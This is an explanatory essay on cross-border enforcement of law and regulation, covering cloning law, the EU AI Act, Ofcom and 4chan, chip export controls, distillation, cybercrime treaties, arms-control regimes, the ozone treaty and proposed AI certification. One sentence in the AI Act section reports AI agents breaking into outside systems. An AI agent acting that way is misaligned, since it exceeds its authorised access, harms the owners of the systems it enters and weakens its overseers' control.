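France's bioethics law of 2004 added "crimes against the human species" to the penal code. They include eugenics and reproductive cloning, according to a summary by the Paris public hospitals (AP-HP), *Présentation sommaire de la loi n° 2004-800 du 6 août 2004*. A doctor who tries to produce a cloned child faces up to 30 years in prison. Anyone who lets a doctor take their cells, eggs or sperm for this purpose commits a lesser offence, punishable by up to ten years in prison and a fine of €150,000.

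French law applies to any serious crime that a French citizen commits abroad (Université Paris Nanterre, *Extraits du code pénal*). For lesser offences, the act normally has to be illegal in the other country too, and either the victim or that country's authorities must complain first. *Article L2163-2*, as published by French Business Law, drops both conditions for people who give cells for cloning, and also covers foreigners who usually live in France. A note to a failed amendment on surrogacy in the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, explains the same wording and mentions similar extensions for sexual offences against children.

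French prosecutors could therefore charge a woman from Lyon who gave her cells to a clinic in a country where cloning is legal. But for lesser offences, parliament has to specify each time that the law covers acts that are legal where they take place, and it did not do so for advertising cloning. In an answer published by the Assemblée nationale, a minister explained that France can punish a citizen who promotes cloning abroad only if promoting it is also a crime in that country. Material that people can view in France is a separate matter.

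French prosecutors would find it hard to prove that a clinic abroad had cloned someone. French police cannot search a foreign clinic, and a country that allows cloning has little reason to search it for them. Many treaties let a government refuse to help investigate something that its own law permits. A cloned child looks like any other, so prosecutors would need DNA from both the child and the person copied. Parents who came forward would incriminate themselves. French prosecution would also pose little risk to a foreign doctor who never visits France.

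Suppose the French authorities have a 20% chance of hearing about a trip to a cloning clinic, a 30% chance of then getting enough evidence, and an 80% chance of arresting the suspect. The chance of all three is about 5%. If the clinic's government handed over records, raising the chance of getting enough evidence to 90%, the overall chance would be about 14%. Even 5% might deter a French doctor with a career to lose, though perhaps not a grieving parent. Since nobody has credibly cloned a child, the law has probably never had a real test.

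### What an AI company would lose by leaving Europe

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's AI Act against providers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. It can evaluate a model, restrict its access to the EU market, and fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*, August 2026). The maximum fine would be €300 million for a company with a turnover of €10 billion, and €15 million, or 15% of turnover, for one with a turnover of €100 million.

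The Act applies to any provider that puts a model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. Most foreign providers must appoint a representative in the EU, much as foreign car makers must name someone in the United States to receive legal papers.

A provider that wants European customers has a strong reason to comply. Suppose it earns €2 billion a year in profit from them and would have to spend €200 million to follow the rules. It should comply even if it thinks the Commission could never collect a fine, because it could lose the whole market by refusing. A provider of that size probably also has offices and bank accounts in Europe, so the Commission could collect the fine.

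Tran mentions that the Act may influence how other countries govern AI, through what scholars call the Brussels Effect. One reason is that companies sometimes find it cheaper to follow the strictest rules everywhere than to make different versions of a product. But a provider can instead sell a separate European version or stay out of Europe. People elsewhere then gain nothing from the Act, and Europeans remain exposed to any harm the model causes across borders.

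The Commission gained these powers only recently. Reuters reported in December 2026 that the Commission was planning to investigate Anthropic and OpenAI after AI agents broke into outside systems, and those investigations may be an early test of the powers.

### Why 4chan has not paid

The threat of losing a market means much less to a company with no assets there and little income from it. The American forum 4chan, which is fighting Britain's online safety regulator, says it has no presence or operations outside the United States.

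Ofcom's *Investigation into 4chan and its compliance with duties to protect its users* (2025) records a first fine of £20,000 in October 2025, for failing to answer two requests for information. The £520,000 in penalties followed in March 2026, including £450,000 for not checking users' ages. Ofcom also threatened penalties totalling £800 a day if 4chan still did not comply, but these would stop after about 60 days, so they could add at most £48,000. After that, 4chan would face no further penalties unless Ofcom took new action. When Ofcom renewed its demand for payment in July, 4chan's lawyer, Preston Byrne, replied with an AI-generated picture of a hamster, according to Scottish Legal News' *And finally… spin your wheels*.

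The American judge who dismissed 4chan's suit against Ofcom also gave Ofcom little hope of collecting the money. *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case* (Byrne, 2026) quotes the judge as saying that American courts generally do not enforce foreign judgments that violate the US Constitution, and do not necessarily have to enforce foreign penalties at all. In 1995 a court in Washington refused to enforce a British libel judgment because it conflicted with the constitutional right to free speech. The judge's remarks do not bind other courts, since the suit failed on a different point. But in October 2026 Ofcom's chief executive, Melanie Dawes, told a parliamentary committee that if foreign courts got in the way, at some point "we have to accept that we won't be able to recover that money".

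Byrne calls this a defeat for Ofcom, which seems fair for its attempt to collect from 4chan but not for its wider work. By Byrne's count, Ofcom has sent orders to about 200 American platforms and only four have refused, all of them Byrne's clients. Some of the others may have ignored Ofcom without saying so. Tsai (2026), in *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in 4chan Case*, quotes a report of the same hearing, according to which four of the fined sites had blocked British users, which counts as a success for the Act even if they never pay, and three were carrying on unchanged.

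Ofcom could also ask a court to make British internet providers block 4chan. Byrne says 4chan is prepared for this. Users could get round a block with a VPN, which makes their connection appear to come from another country, though casual visitors might not bother.

Ofcom's *What happens when a company doesn't pay a fine* (2026) explains that the regulator cannot get a site blocked for an unpaid fine alone. Griffiths suggests that Parliament change this and make clear that a court order can extend to copies of a blocked site without a new hearing. The first change would put more pressure on companies that want to keep or regain British users, but not on those that have left Britain for good.

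### Chips that Chinese companies could rent but not buy

Export controls work by withholding something foreigners need. Since October 2022, the United States has expanded its controls on advanced AI chips, though unevenly, to limit what Chinese companies can get. It claims authority even over chips made in Taiwan, because their makers use American technology.

Before November 2026, exporters already needed a licence to send advanced chips to a company headquartered in China, even if the chips were going elsewhere. BIS (2026), the US Commerce Department's export control bureau, confirmed this in guidance issued in May. But a Malaysian company, say, could buy chips for its own data centre and rent out their computing power over the internet. A Chinese customer could then train a model on the chips without owning them or bringing them into China.

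BIS says its rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round existing restrictions. According to a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), anyone who ships advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world needs a licence if they know the centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies from China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo.

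The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it works on. That equals about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, far fewer than a developer needs to train a leading model. Data centres that work together as a single system count as one, so an operator cannot avoid the rule by splitting a large job between them. The rule also applies if a data centre takes on Chinese customers after buying the chips. Separately, exporters now need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because BIS fears that the chips may end up in Chinese hands. Many American-owned buyers are exempt.

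American officials can restrict future chip exports to a Malaysian data centre, but they cannot directly cut off its Chinese customers. Centres that already serve Chinese companies on this scale have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". An operator that wants to buy the next generation of chips will take this seriously. An operator content with its present chips can hold out for longer, though those chips will gradually become outdated. Ofcom has no comparable leverage over 4chan, because 4chan does not need to buy anything from Britain.

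The rule depends heavily on what the exporter knows. A Chinese company could rent computing power through a front company in another country, and the exporter may not find out who the real customer is. Several unconnected data centres could also each rent out slightly less than the threshold. That would be enough for many smaller jobs, but training one large model this way would be hard because connecting the centres would bring them under the rule.

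It is too early to measure the effect. EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026) notes that BIS did not quantify the problem when it announced the rule. The best available evidence is a forecast that The Business Times reported in November, citing unnamed sources, in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. The Chinese developer Moonshot reportedly expected the time between its major models to double to a year or more if it lost all access to overseas data centres. Even if that forecast is right, the rule would slow Moonshot but not stop it.

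### Learning from a rival's model

Chinese developers can also benefit from American chips without renting them. In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a stronger model and trains its own model on the answers. The developer still needs chips for this training but avoids much of the work of discovering how to produce good answers.

On 8 September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...*. Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* that Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique in talks with the United States in July. Distillation is indeed common in the industry and not illegal in itself. The American complaint is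 stronger if it concerns broken contracts, because OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' answers to build competing models. But an American court judgment against a company with no American assets would be about as hard to collect in China as Ofcom's fines are in the United States.

Customs officers cannot stop distillation, because a model's answers travel over the internet and look like those sent to any other customer. American developers have to detect it themselves. If a Chinese company wants 10 million answers and an American developer closes each suspicious account after 20,000, the company needs 500 accounts. Stricter identity checks would make it harder to open that many, but they would also inconvenience honest customers, and resellers could still pass on access.

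Sources disagree about how much distillation has helped China. An unnamed American official told Reuters it was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers described it as one factor among several. If the official is right, tighter chip controls will slow China less than their supporters hope, at least until American developers get better at spotting distillation.

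### Help from foreign police

A state that cannot reach a suspect or the evidence may be able to get help from the government that can. The Budapest Convention, the Council of Europe's 2001 cybercrime treaty, is designed to make this easier. Each member must have a contact point available at all hours and be able to order a company to preserve data for at least 60 days, so that the other country has time to make a formal request.

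If somebody attacks a German hospital's computers through a server in Chile, German police can ask their Chilean counterparts to preserve the server's records that day, before the owner deletes them. A Chilean court can then decide whether to hand the records over. German police never act on Chilean soil, and Chile can refuse if it thinks helping would harm its security or other essential interests.

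The convention had 82 parties on 2 June 2026, according to the Cybercrime Convention Committee's *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026). Another two countries had signed but not ratified it, and 13 had been invited to join. Russia and China are not parties. A newer protocol would let investigators ask an internet company in another country directly for a customer's identity, which should be much faster. By June, 48 countries had signed but not ratified the protocol, and four had ratified it, one short of the five it needs to take effect.

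The United Nations has a newer cybercrime treaty, which Russia first proposed and the General Assembly adopted in 2024. Propp (2026), in *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*, reports that by 4 December 2026, 96 countries had signed it, including Britain and Canada but not the United States. Only three had ratified it. It will take effect 90 days after the fortieth ratification, according to Global Partners Digital's *UN Cyber Processes (AHC & UNCC)*.

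Governments seem much more willing to sign than to ratify. The Dutch Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* records 13 signatures in four days in September 2026, including those of India and Indonesia. At the rate of ratification since the treaty opened in October 2025, the 37 ratifications still needed would take more than 13 years. The pace will probably pick up, since many parliaments need to change their laws before ratifying.

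The UN convention could eventually cover countries outside the Budapest system, including some from which criminals now operate safely. But no treaty can make a government catch hackers it wants to protect. Vietnam, which hosted the signing ceremony, has declared that it will use the convention as a basis for extradition only with countries that do the same.

Wider membership also makes it harder to agree on what counts as a crime. *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026) describes proposals to add offences before anyone has seen how the convention works. China wants to criminalise deliberately spreading false information using AI. Russia proposes a longer list of offences, including extremism and offences about historical content, and also wants more electronic surveillance powers. If governments accepted these proposals, a member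 could receive a request for evidence against a journalist or a historian. The EU and Britain want proof of a gap in existing law before they consider new offences. A treaty limited to countries that trust each other avoids much of this problem but leaves out many of the places where cooperation is weakest.

### States with a law but no laboratory

A treaty imposes similar duties on members with very different means. Kiribati, a Pacific state with roughly 130,000 people, joined the Budapest Convention in 2024. To keep one person on duty 168 hours a week, a country needs more than four full-time officers, not counting cover for illness and holidays. It also needs technicians who can recover data from a seized phone and prosecutors who can explain that data to a judge. A country without these staff can pass a model cybercrime law and still fail to answer a request before the records disappear.

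A regulator needs even more resources to oversee AI. To check a developer's safety tests, it needs computers powerful enough to run the model and engineers who could earn far more at the company they are inspecting. Aaronson (2025), in *The Dangers of AI Nationalism and Beggar-Thy-Neighbour Policies*, notes that US government spending on AI research rose to an estimated $3.1 billion in 2024, and that most countries cannot match what the richest ones spend. This money pays for research, not inspections, but it helps train the experts regulators need to hire.

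Rich countries can also lack the means to enforce their rules. The American agency in charge of the new rules on DNA orders doesn't have enough money for the work, and Britain's Ofcom often has to hire private specialists abroad to find out who owes it a fine.

United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage* suggests that countries with limited capacity adopt international technical standards and accept safety certificates from elsewhere. They would then not have to write their own rules or repeat expensive tests. They would still need inspectors to find out whether a local hospital was using an uncertified model, or whether a company had changed a model after certification. Victims of any harm would also need competent courts or another source of compensation. Tran raises the possibility of governments or international institutions covering losses where private insurance is weak,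 as they have for vaccine injuries and nuclear accidents.

### Does this reach belong only to large countries?

Most countries cannot use access to their market to make foreign companies follow their rules, as the EU does. Suppose a small country's AI rules would cost a foreign provider €5 million a year, and the provider makes only €2 million there. The provider will leave, and people in that country will lose the service. If ten such countries adopted the same rules, the provider could meet them all for the same €5 million and still make €15 million, so it would probably stay. Small countries can therefore gain some reach by acting together, but they have to agree on the rules first.

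| Tool | What gives it force | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal law that follows citizens | Offenders return home or have property there | Any country with working police and courts |
| Market access | Companies want to keep their customers | Large markets, or small ones acting together |
| Export controls | Foreigners need a product they cannot easily get elsewhere | The few countries that control such a product |
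| Police and court cooperation | Another government is willing to help | Countries that can make and answer requests |

The objection is strongest against export controls. Very few countries control anything as valuable as advanced chips, and those without such a product have to accept other countries' decisions. Aaronson argues that the American controls may be a "beggar-thy-neighbour" policy, which benefits one country at the expense of others, and that such policies could break trade rules and reduce trust. Trade agreements make exceptions for national security, so it is uncertain whether the controls break the rules. The loss of trust is a more serious problem for AI safety. The United States and China would each need some confidence in the other before agreeing to limits, and a country that believes its rival wants to keep it poor will be slow to accept that a limit is meant for safety.

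Countries are already retaliating. Two bills in the US Congress, the GRANITE Act and the HOMEFRONT Act, would remove the immunity that protected Ofcom from 4chan's suit, so that Americans could sue foreign regulators over orders like Ofcom's. In October 2025 China copied the American approach to chips and announced that foreign companies would need its permission to export products containing even small amounts of its rare earths, a group of metals used in electronics and weapons. It suspended the rule within weeks as part of a truce with the United States, but had shown it could make similar threats.

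A government seems less likely to provoke retaliation when it acts on its own territory. Even Byrne accepts that Britain has the sovereign right to block 4chan within its borders, and objects mainly to its attempts to punish an American company in the United States. Export controls are harder to confine to one country because they are meant to change what happens in others. They also give their targets a reason to find other suppliers, and each new restriction gives China more reason to build its own chip industry.

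## What kinds of agreement fit which risks, and how they have performed

A country that tries to control conduct abroad by itself often provokes retaliation, and most countries have little leverage. Agreements can ease both problems, but they take very different forms, and each form needs different members.

| Form of agreement | Risk it suits | Who has to be inside | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to pass national laws | Small groups that could do great harm from any country | Every state | UN Security Council Resolution 1540 |
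| Supplier group | Dangerous work that needs a scarce input | Every major supplier | Nuclear Suppliers Group |
| Ban or limit with inspectors | Weapons that a state might build in secret | Every state able to build them | Nuclear and chemical weapons treaties |
| Treaty with trade measures | Harm that adds up across countries, from goods that firms could make elsewhere | Enough large markets to make staying out costly | Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer |
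| Certification of countries | Unsafe products and services from private companies | The largest markets | Aviation safety, and a proposal for civilian AI |

### A law in every country

In February 2004 the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan confessed on television to selling nuclear technology abroad. Two months later the UN Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1540 (*S/RES/1540 (2004)*), which aims to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from anyone not acting for a government. The resolution forbids states to help such people obtain these weapons and requires every state to "adopt and enforce appropriate effective laws" to stop them. States must also guard dangerous materials and control their export.

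A treaty binds only the countries that join it. The Security Council instead used Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which lets it impose duties on all UN members when it finds a threat to peace. This suits a risk that one badly guarded laboratory anywhere may create. The resolution also required governments to give up very little, which helped, since hardly any of them want terrorists to have a nuclear weapon. The five permanent members, each of which could have vetoed the resolution, all had nuclear weapons and an interest in keeping them scarce.

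By March 2026, 185 of the UN's 193 members had reported on their measures under Resolution 1540, and 157 had named an official to deal with the subject, according to the Security Council Report's *Non-Proliferation* (2026). But a country can report a law that nobody enforces. The 1540 Committee, which oversees the resolution, summarises each country's measures in a table, but its *1540 Matrices* warn that these tables are not a tool for measuring compliance. The resolution sets no penalty for states that ignore it.

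The committee is also short of staff and divided. In March 2026 six of its nine expert posts were filled. The experts need every committee member's approval for their proposals. The United States wants to give them more freedom, while Russia wants to keep them under strict direction. American diplomats complained that one member's opposition had stopped the experts from attending regional meetings. In December 2025 the committee held its first training course for Latin American and Caribbean officials since 2016. It must complete a full review of the resolution by December 2027.

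Terrorists had never used a nuclear weapon before 2004, so the fact that they have not used one since is little evidence that the resolution works. It did not stop Islamic State from making mustard gas and using it in Syria and Iraq. Neither country's government controlled the areas where the group operated, so neither had police there to enforce its laws.

A similar resolution could require every country to make its DNA suppliers screen their orders. Governments would have little reason to refuse, but the poorer ones would need money and training, and someone would have to test whether the screening worked.

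### Suppliers who refuse to sell

India's first nuclear test, in 1974, used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The following year, seven supplier countries began meeting in London to agree on conditions for nuclear exports. These meetings grew into the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which has 48 member governments. They keep common lists of sensitive goods, and since 1992 they have sold the most important ones only to countries that accept international inspection of all their nuclear activities. The rules are political promises that each member carries out through its own export laws.

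As with DNA orders, one willing supplier can undo the others' refusals. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) describes how export control groups try to prevent this through a "no undercut" policy. Members tell each other about sensitive sales, so a buyer cannot shop around for the most willing exporter.

A supplier group is much easier to set up than a worldwide treaty because the buyers do not have to agree. But the group has to include every important supplier and keep up with what buyers want. In the 1980s Iraq bought machine tools and other equipment for its secret nuclear programme from companies in Nuclear Suppliers Group countries, because the group's list covered only goods made specially for nuclear use. The members had not met for more than a decade. They added a list of goods with both civilian and nuclear uses in 1992. Khan's network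 exploited another gap. It had centrifuge parts for Libya made in Malaysia and shipped through Dubai, neither of which was in the group.

Members also bend the rules for friendly countries. In 2008 the group exempted India from the inspection condition at the request of the United States, although India had nuclear weapons and had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. China has continued to build reactors in Pakistan, which other members regard as a breach. Pakistan and North Korea built nuclear weapons despite export controls. The controls probably slowed their programs and made them more expensive, though nobody can say by how much.

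Advanced AI chips have few suppliers, so a supplier group looks promising for them. But China, the country the United States most wants to restrict, is also the most likely to become a major supplier. It would have to join the group eventually or its exports would undo the controls, and as a member it could probably block new rules. Something like this has happened in the Wassenaar Arrangement, a similar group for conventional arms and dual-use technology. Russia has blocked many additions to the group's control list since invading Ukraine in 2022, and several members have introduced controls without waiting for agreement.

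### Counting nuclear material

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 has about 190 members. The United States, Russia, Britain, France and China, which had all tested nuclear weapons before 1967, may keep them but promised to negotiate disarmament. The other members promised never to acquire any, in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. Near-universal membership is not enough if one country's absence gives a rival reason to stay out too. Pakistan, for instance, had little reason to renounce the bomb while India was free to build one.

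Non-Proliferation Treaty members that have no nuclear weapons must declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Its inspectors measure the material, take samples, seal containers and install cameras to check that none has gone missing. The agency assumes that 8 kg of plutonium could be enough for a bomb. If a plant processes 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and the measurements may be off by 1%, inspectors cannot account for 80 kg, enough for ten bombs, by measurement alone. Seals and cameras are therefore as important as measurements at such plants.

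At first, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency mostly visited sites that governments had declared. After the Gulf War of 1991, they discovered that Iraq had run a large secret nuclear weapons programme, partly at a site they had been inspecting. In 1997 the agency introduced the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that gives inspectors access to more places and lets them take environmental samples there. Around 140 countries have brought it into force. Iran stopped applying it in 2021.

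At least five members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty have broken its rules. Inspectors were the first to expose only one, North Korea, whose plutonium samples in 1992 did not match its declaration. A war revealed most of Iraq's programme, an exile group publicised Iran's enrichment plant, Israeli intelligence found Syria's reactor, and American and British intelligence uncovered Libya's purchases. Inspections have a poor record of finding hidden sites but a better one at declared sites, since most of these governments built secret facilities instead of trying to take material from places the inspectors watched.

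In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons within about a decade. More than 60 years later, nine do. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is part of the reason, but American pressure also led South Korea and Taiwan to give up their programmes, and many other countries relied on an ally's nuclear weapons for protection.

Punishing violators of nuclear agreements has been much harder than exposing them. The International Atomic Energy Agency can refer a case to the UN Security Council, where any permanent member can block action. North Korea tested its first bomb in 2006 and has kept its weapons through two decades of sanctions. In 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the panel of experts that monitored those sanctions.

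### Inspectors shut out of Iran

In June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its inspection agreement. Israel attacked the next day, and the United States later joined in bombing Iran's nuclear sites. Iran has not let inspectors return to those sites since. It declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan in 2025 that inspectors have never seen, and Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) says the agency is increasingly worried about it. More strikes hit nuclear facilities in the war that began on 28 February 2026, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*.

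Before the first attack, the agency estimated that Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, not far below weapons grade. That amount contains about 264 kg of uranium-235, the isotope used in bombs. The agency considers 25 kg of uranium-235 potentially enough for one bomb, so with further enrichment Iran would have enough material for about ten. Inspectors can no longer confirm where the uranium is.

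Iran told the agency in November that it could not discuss monitoring while it faced military threats (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*, 2026). At a board meeting the following week, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). Both sides have a point. Iran had broken its obligations before the attacks, and its refusal now hides whatever it is doing. But a government that expects to be bombed will worry that inspectors' reports could help an enemy choose targets. Other countries may also conclude that accepting inspectors does not protect them from attack.

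The dispute also prevented agreement at the treaty's review conference in New York, where diplomats from 130 countries spent four weeks. The final draft included a line saying that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. American diplomats insisted on keeping it, while Iran rejected it and objected to the removal of an earlier passage condemning the attacks. On 22 May 2026 the conference president, Do Hung Viet, gave up on a consensus. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) quotes him as calling a third failure "disastrous for this regime". The conferences of 2015 and 2022 had also ended without agreement.

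That assessment may be too gloomy. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, points out that each of the three conferences deadlocked over a single regional issue, and recommends keeping such issues from dominating future conferences. The treaty remains in force, and inspections continue in most countries even when a conference fails to agree on a closing document. Inspectors' loss of access to Iran is a more serious problem than the deadlocks.

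### Chemical weapons, with and without consent

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons for all 193 members, including the great powers. Israel has signed but not ratified it, while Egypt and North Korea have done neither. Members must declare their stocks and destroy them under the supervision of inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), who also visit ordinary chemical plants. Members may not trade certain chemicals with countries outside the treaty, which gives countries with a chemical industry a reason to join.

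The inspectors confirmed the destruction of about 72,000 tonnes of declared chemical weapons. The United States destroyed the last of its stock in 2023, 11 years after the final deadline. Perhaps no other treaty has eliminated so many weapons under inspection.

The convention has worked less well against states that lie. Syria joined in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus, and handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. OPCW investigators later concluded that the Syrian air force had dropped sarin and chlorine in 2017 and 2018. Members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021, a mild penalty. The OPCW began to get real cooperation only after President Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024 and a new government took over. Britain blamed Russia for the 2018 nerve agent attack in Salisbury, which Russia denied.

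Any member of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site in another member country at short notice. This is formally one of the strongest inspection powers in any treaty, but no member used it in the convention's first 25 years. A government that demands an inspection may embarrass itself if the inspectors find nothing, and may face a similar demand in return.

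The Biological Weapons Convention has nearly as many members as the Chemical Weapons Convention but no inspectors. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons employs about 500 people, while the biological convention has a support unit of about four people. A member that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council. Russia did so in 2022, accusing the United States of running a biological weapons programme in Ukraine, and the Council rejected its request for an investigation. With no inspectors to examine the claim, governments mostly sided with whichever country they already trusted.

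Inspections explain only part of the difference between how the chemical and biological weapons treaties have performed. An army needs tonnes of a chemical weapon, which inspectors can count, but it can grow a biological weapon from one vial. Better inspections could still make cheating on the biological treaty riskier, but they could not account for biological weapons as they do for chemical stockpiles.

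### How trade measures closed the ozone treaty's gaps

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases that manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, destroy the ozone that shields people from ultraviolet light. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required its members to cut CFC production and later to end it. A country that stayed out would still have benefited from the members' cuts and could have taken over their CFC business.

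The Montreal Protocol dealt with this by banning trade in CFCs between members and non-members. Such threats often fail because a trade ban also hurts the countries that impose it. Barrett explains in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* that this threat was believable because members feared losing production to non-members. They had good reason to carry it out, since cutting off trade protected their own industries. When Russia said in the 1990s that it would miss its targets, the other members only had to hint at trade restrictions to get it to comply.

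Poor countries had done little to damage the ozone layer and would have found the chemicals that replaced CFCs expensive. The protocol gave them extra time, and in 1990 rich countries agreed to create a fund to cover their costs. China and India joined soon afterwards. Barrett thinks the threat of sanctions would have been unfair without these payments. With the fund in place, members had to make sure that rich countries kept paying, instead of finding ways to make poor countries cut CFCs.

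Every country eventually joined the Montreal Protocol. But the United States would have gained from getting rid of CFCs even if nobody else had. In 1988 its Environmental Protection Agency estimated that acting alone would bring Americans benefits of about $1.4 trillion, mainly by preventing deaths from skin cancer, at a cost of $21 billion. Most treaties don't start with a major country that has so much to gain by acting alone.

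### When linking trade to a treaty backfires

Trade measures are riskier if outsiders can retaliate. Suppose a country has ten trading partners and would save 3 points by staying out of a treaty. Members and non-members put tariffs on each other, and a country loses 1 point for each partner it exchanges tariffs with. If six of its partners have joined, the country loses 6 points to tariffs by staying out and 4 by joining. Joining saves 2 points on trade, less than the 3 it would give up, so the country stays out. If seven have joined, joining saves 4 points and the country joins.

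If all the countries are alike, they may all end up inside a treaty or all outside it, and a treaty that starts with too few members may set off a trade war and then collapse. *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2019) analyses this problem with a more general model. A treaty can reduce the risk by taking effect only when enough countries have joined. The Montreal Protocol needed at least 11 ratifications from countries that together accounted for two-thirds of world consumption of the chemicals it controlled.

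Barrett and Dannenberg also tested the idea in a laboratory, where groups of players voted on whether to link trade to a shared good. In some groups a single vote could create the link, while others needed a majority large enough to make joining worthwhile for everyone else. Players attempted the link more often under the single-vote rule but succeeded more often under the majority rule, which gave better results overall. Governments have more at stake than the players did, but they face the same temptation to start before they have enough partners.

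A treaty also works better if it covers only a few products. Members of the Montreal Protocol considered banning goods made with CFCs, such as electronics cleaned with them, but never did. Barrett argued in 1999 that a similar approach to climate change would be impractical, because almost every product causes emissions and nobody could work out how much each one had caused. The European Union's carbon border levy, which took full effect in 2026, avoids part of this problem by covering only a few materials, such as steel and cement.

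### The gas that should not have been there

The Montreal Protocol required its members to stop almost all production of CFC-11, which manufacturers used to make insulating foam, by 2010. Old foam would go on leaking the gas, but less each year. In 2018 Stephen Montzka, a scientist at the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, and colleagues reported that the concentration of CFC-11 in the atmosphere was falling only about half as fast as before. They calculated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or 25%, after 2012. Old foam could not easily explain the increase, so somebody was probably making CFC-11 again.

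Journalists and the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, soon found Chinese foam manufacturers who admitted using CFC-11 because it was cheaper. In 2019 another team of scientists used measurements from South Korea and Japan, along with wind models, to trace 40% to 60% of the increase in emissions to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei.

China inspected factories, prosecuted offenders and promised to improve its monitoring. The other members asked for information and more research but imposed no trade sanctions. Global emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, back to roughly the level of 2008 to 2012. If they stay there, the damage to the ozone layer should be small.

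This was a success for monitoring, and it needed no foreign inspectors. But the illegal production went on for about five years before anyone reported it, and scientists could trace it only because monitoring stations happened to be downwind. They never located the source of the rest of the increase. China also had little reason to protect a few small factories that were breaking its own law, so we can't tell from this case how well the treaty would work if a government had ordered the production itself.

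### Certifying countries instead of companies

Trade restrictions can also help enforce safety standards. Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization that would set minimum standards for civilian AI and check whether each country had written them into law and could enforce them. National regulators would license the largest models, the companies that train them and data centres with more than, for example, 1,000 advanced chips. Certified countries would refuse to import products that relied on AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell chips to those countries.

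Aviation works in a similar way. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, audits how well governments oversee their airlines but cannot ground planes. The United States uses the same standards and can bar airlines from countries whose governments fall short. China and the EU have related policies. In 2015 the UN agency raised serious concerns about Thailand, and American regulators downgraded the country later that year. The downgrade stopped Thai airlines from opening new routes to the United States. Thailand reformed its aviation authority but did not regain its American rating until 2025.

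The Financial Action Task Force does something similar for money laundering. It assesses whether countries' laws work in practice, measuring them against 11 outcomes, and puts countries with serious weaknesses on a "grey" or "black" list. Banks elsewhere then become warier of doing business there. Many countries have changed their laws to get off a list, although it is much harder to tell whether criminals launder less money as a result.

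If an international organization certified countries rather than companies, foreign inspectors would stay out of most AI companies. The organization would examine each country's regulator, which would oversee the companies and handle their secrets. Countries that could not afford a capable regulator could ask the organization to monitor companies for them. A few large markets could start the system, and companies elsewhere would then press their governments to qualify.

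Trager and colleagues suggest making the import and export restrictions a condition of certification, so a country that failed to enforce them against an uncertified neighbour would risk losing its own certificate. Enforcement would then be the default, and governments would have to make an effort to avoid it. They acknowledge that this condition could also make the system fragile. If one or two key markets left, others might follow, much as members leave in the tariff example once too few remain.

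The plan has the same weakness Barrett saw in trade measures for climate change. A customs officer can recognise a plane from an uncertified country but can't tell whether a car's designers used an uncertified model. As more industries use AI, the ban would either cover nearly all trade or leave large gaps. It would also do little about open-weight models from uncertified countries, which people can download without importing a product. Trager and colleagues accept that software is harder to control than physical goods and expect that export controls will have to adapt.

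The plan deliberately leaves out military AI, on which its proponents expect agreement to be slower. A government could therefore avoid the standards by moving a project to its armed forces. The great powers also share fewer interests here than in aviation, where all of them want planes to land safely. Certification seems a good fit for commercial AI sold openly across borders, but a poor one for a race between governments, the problem that proposed treaties on superintelligence try to address.

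### Do treaties work at all?

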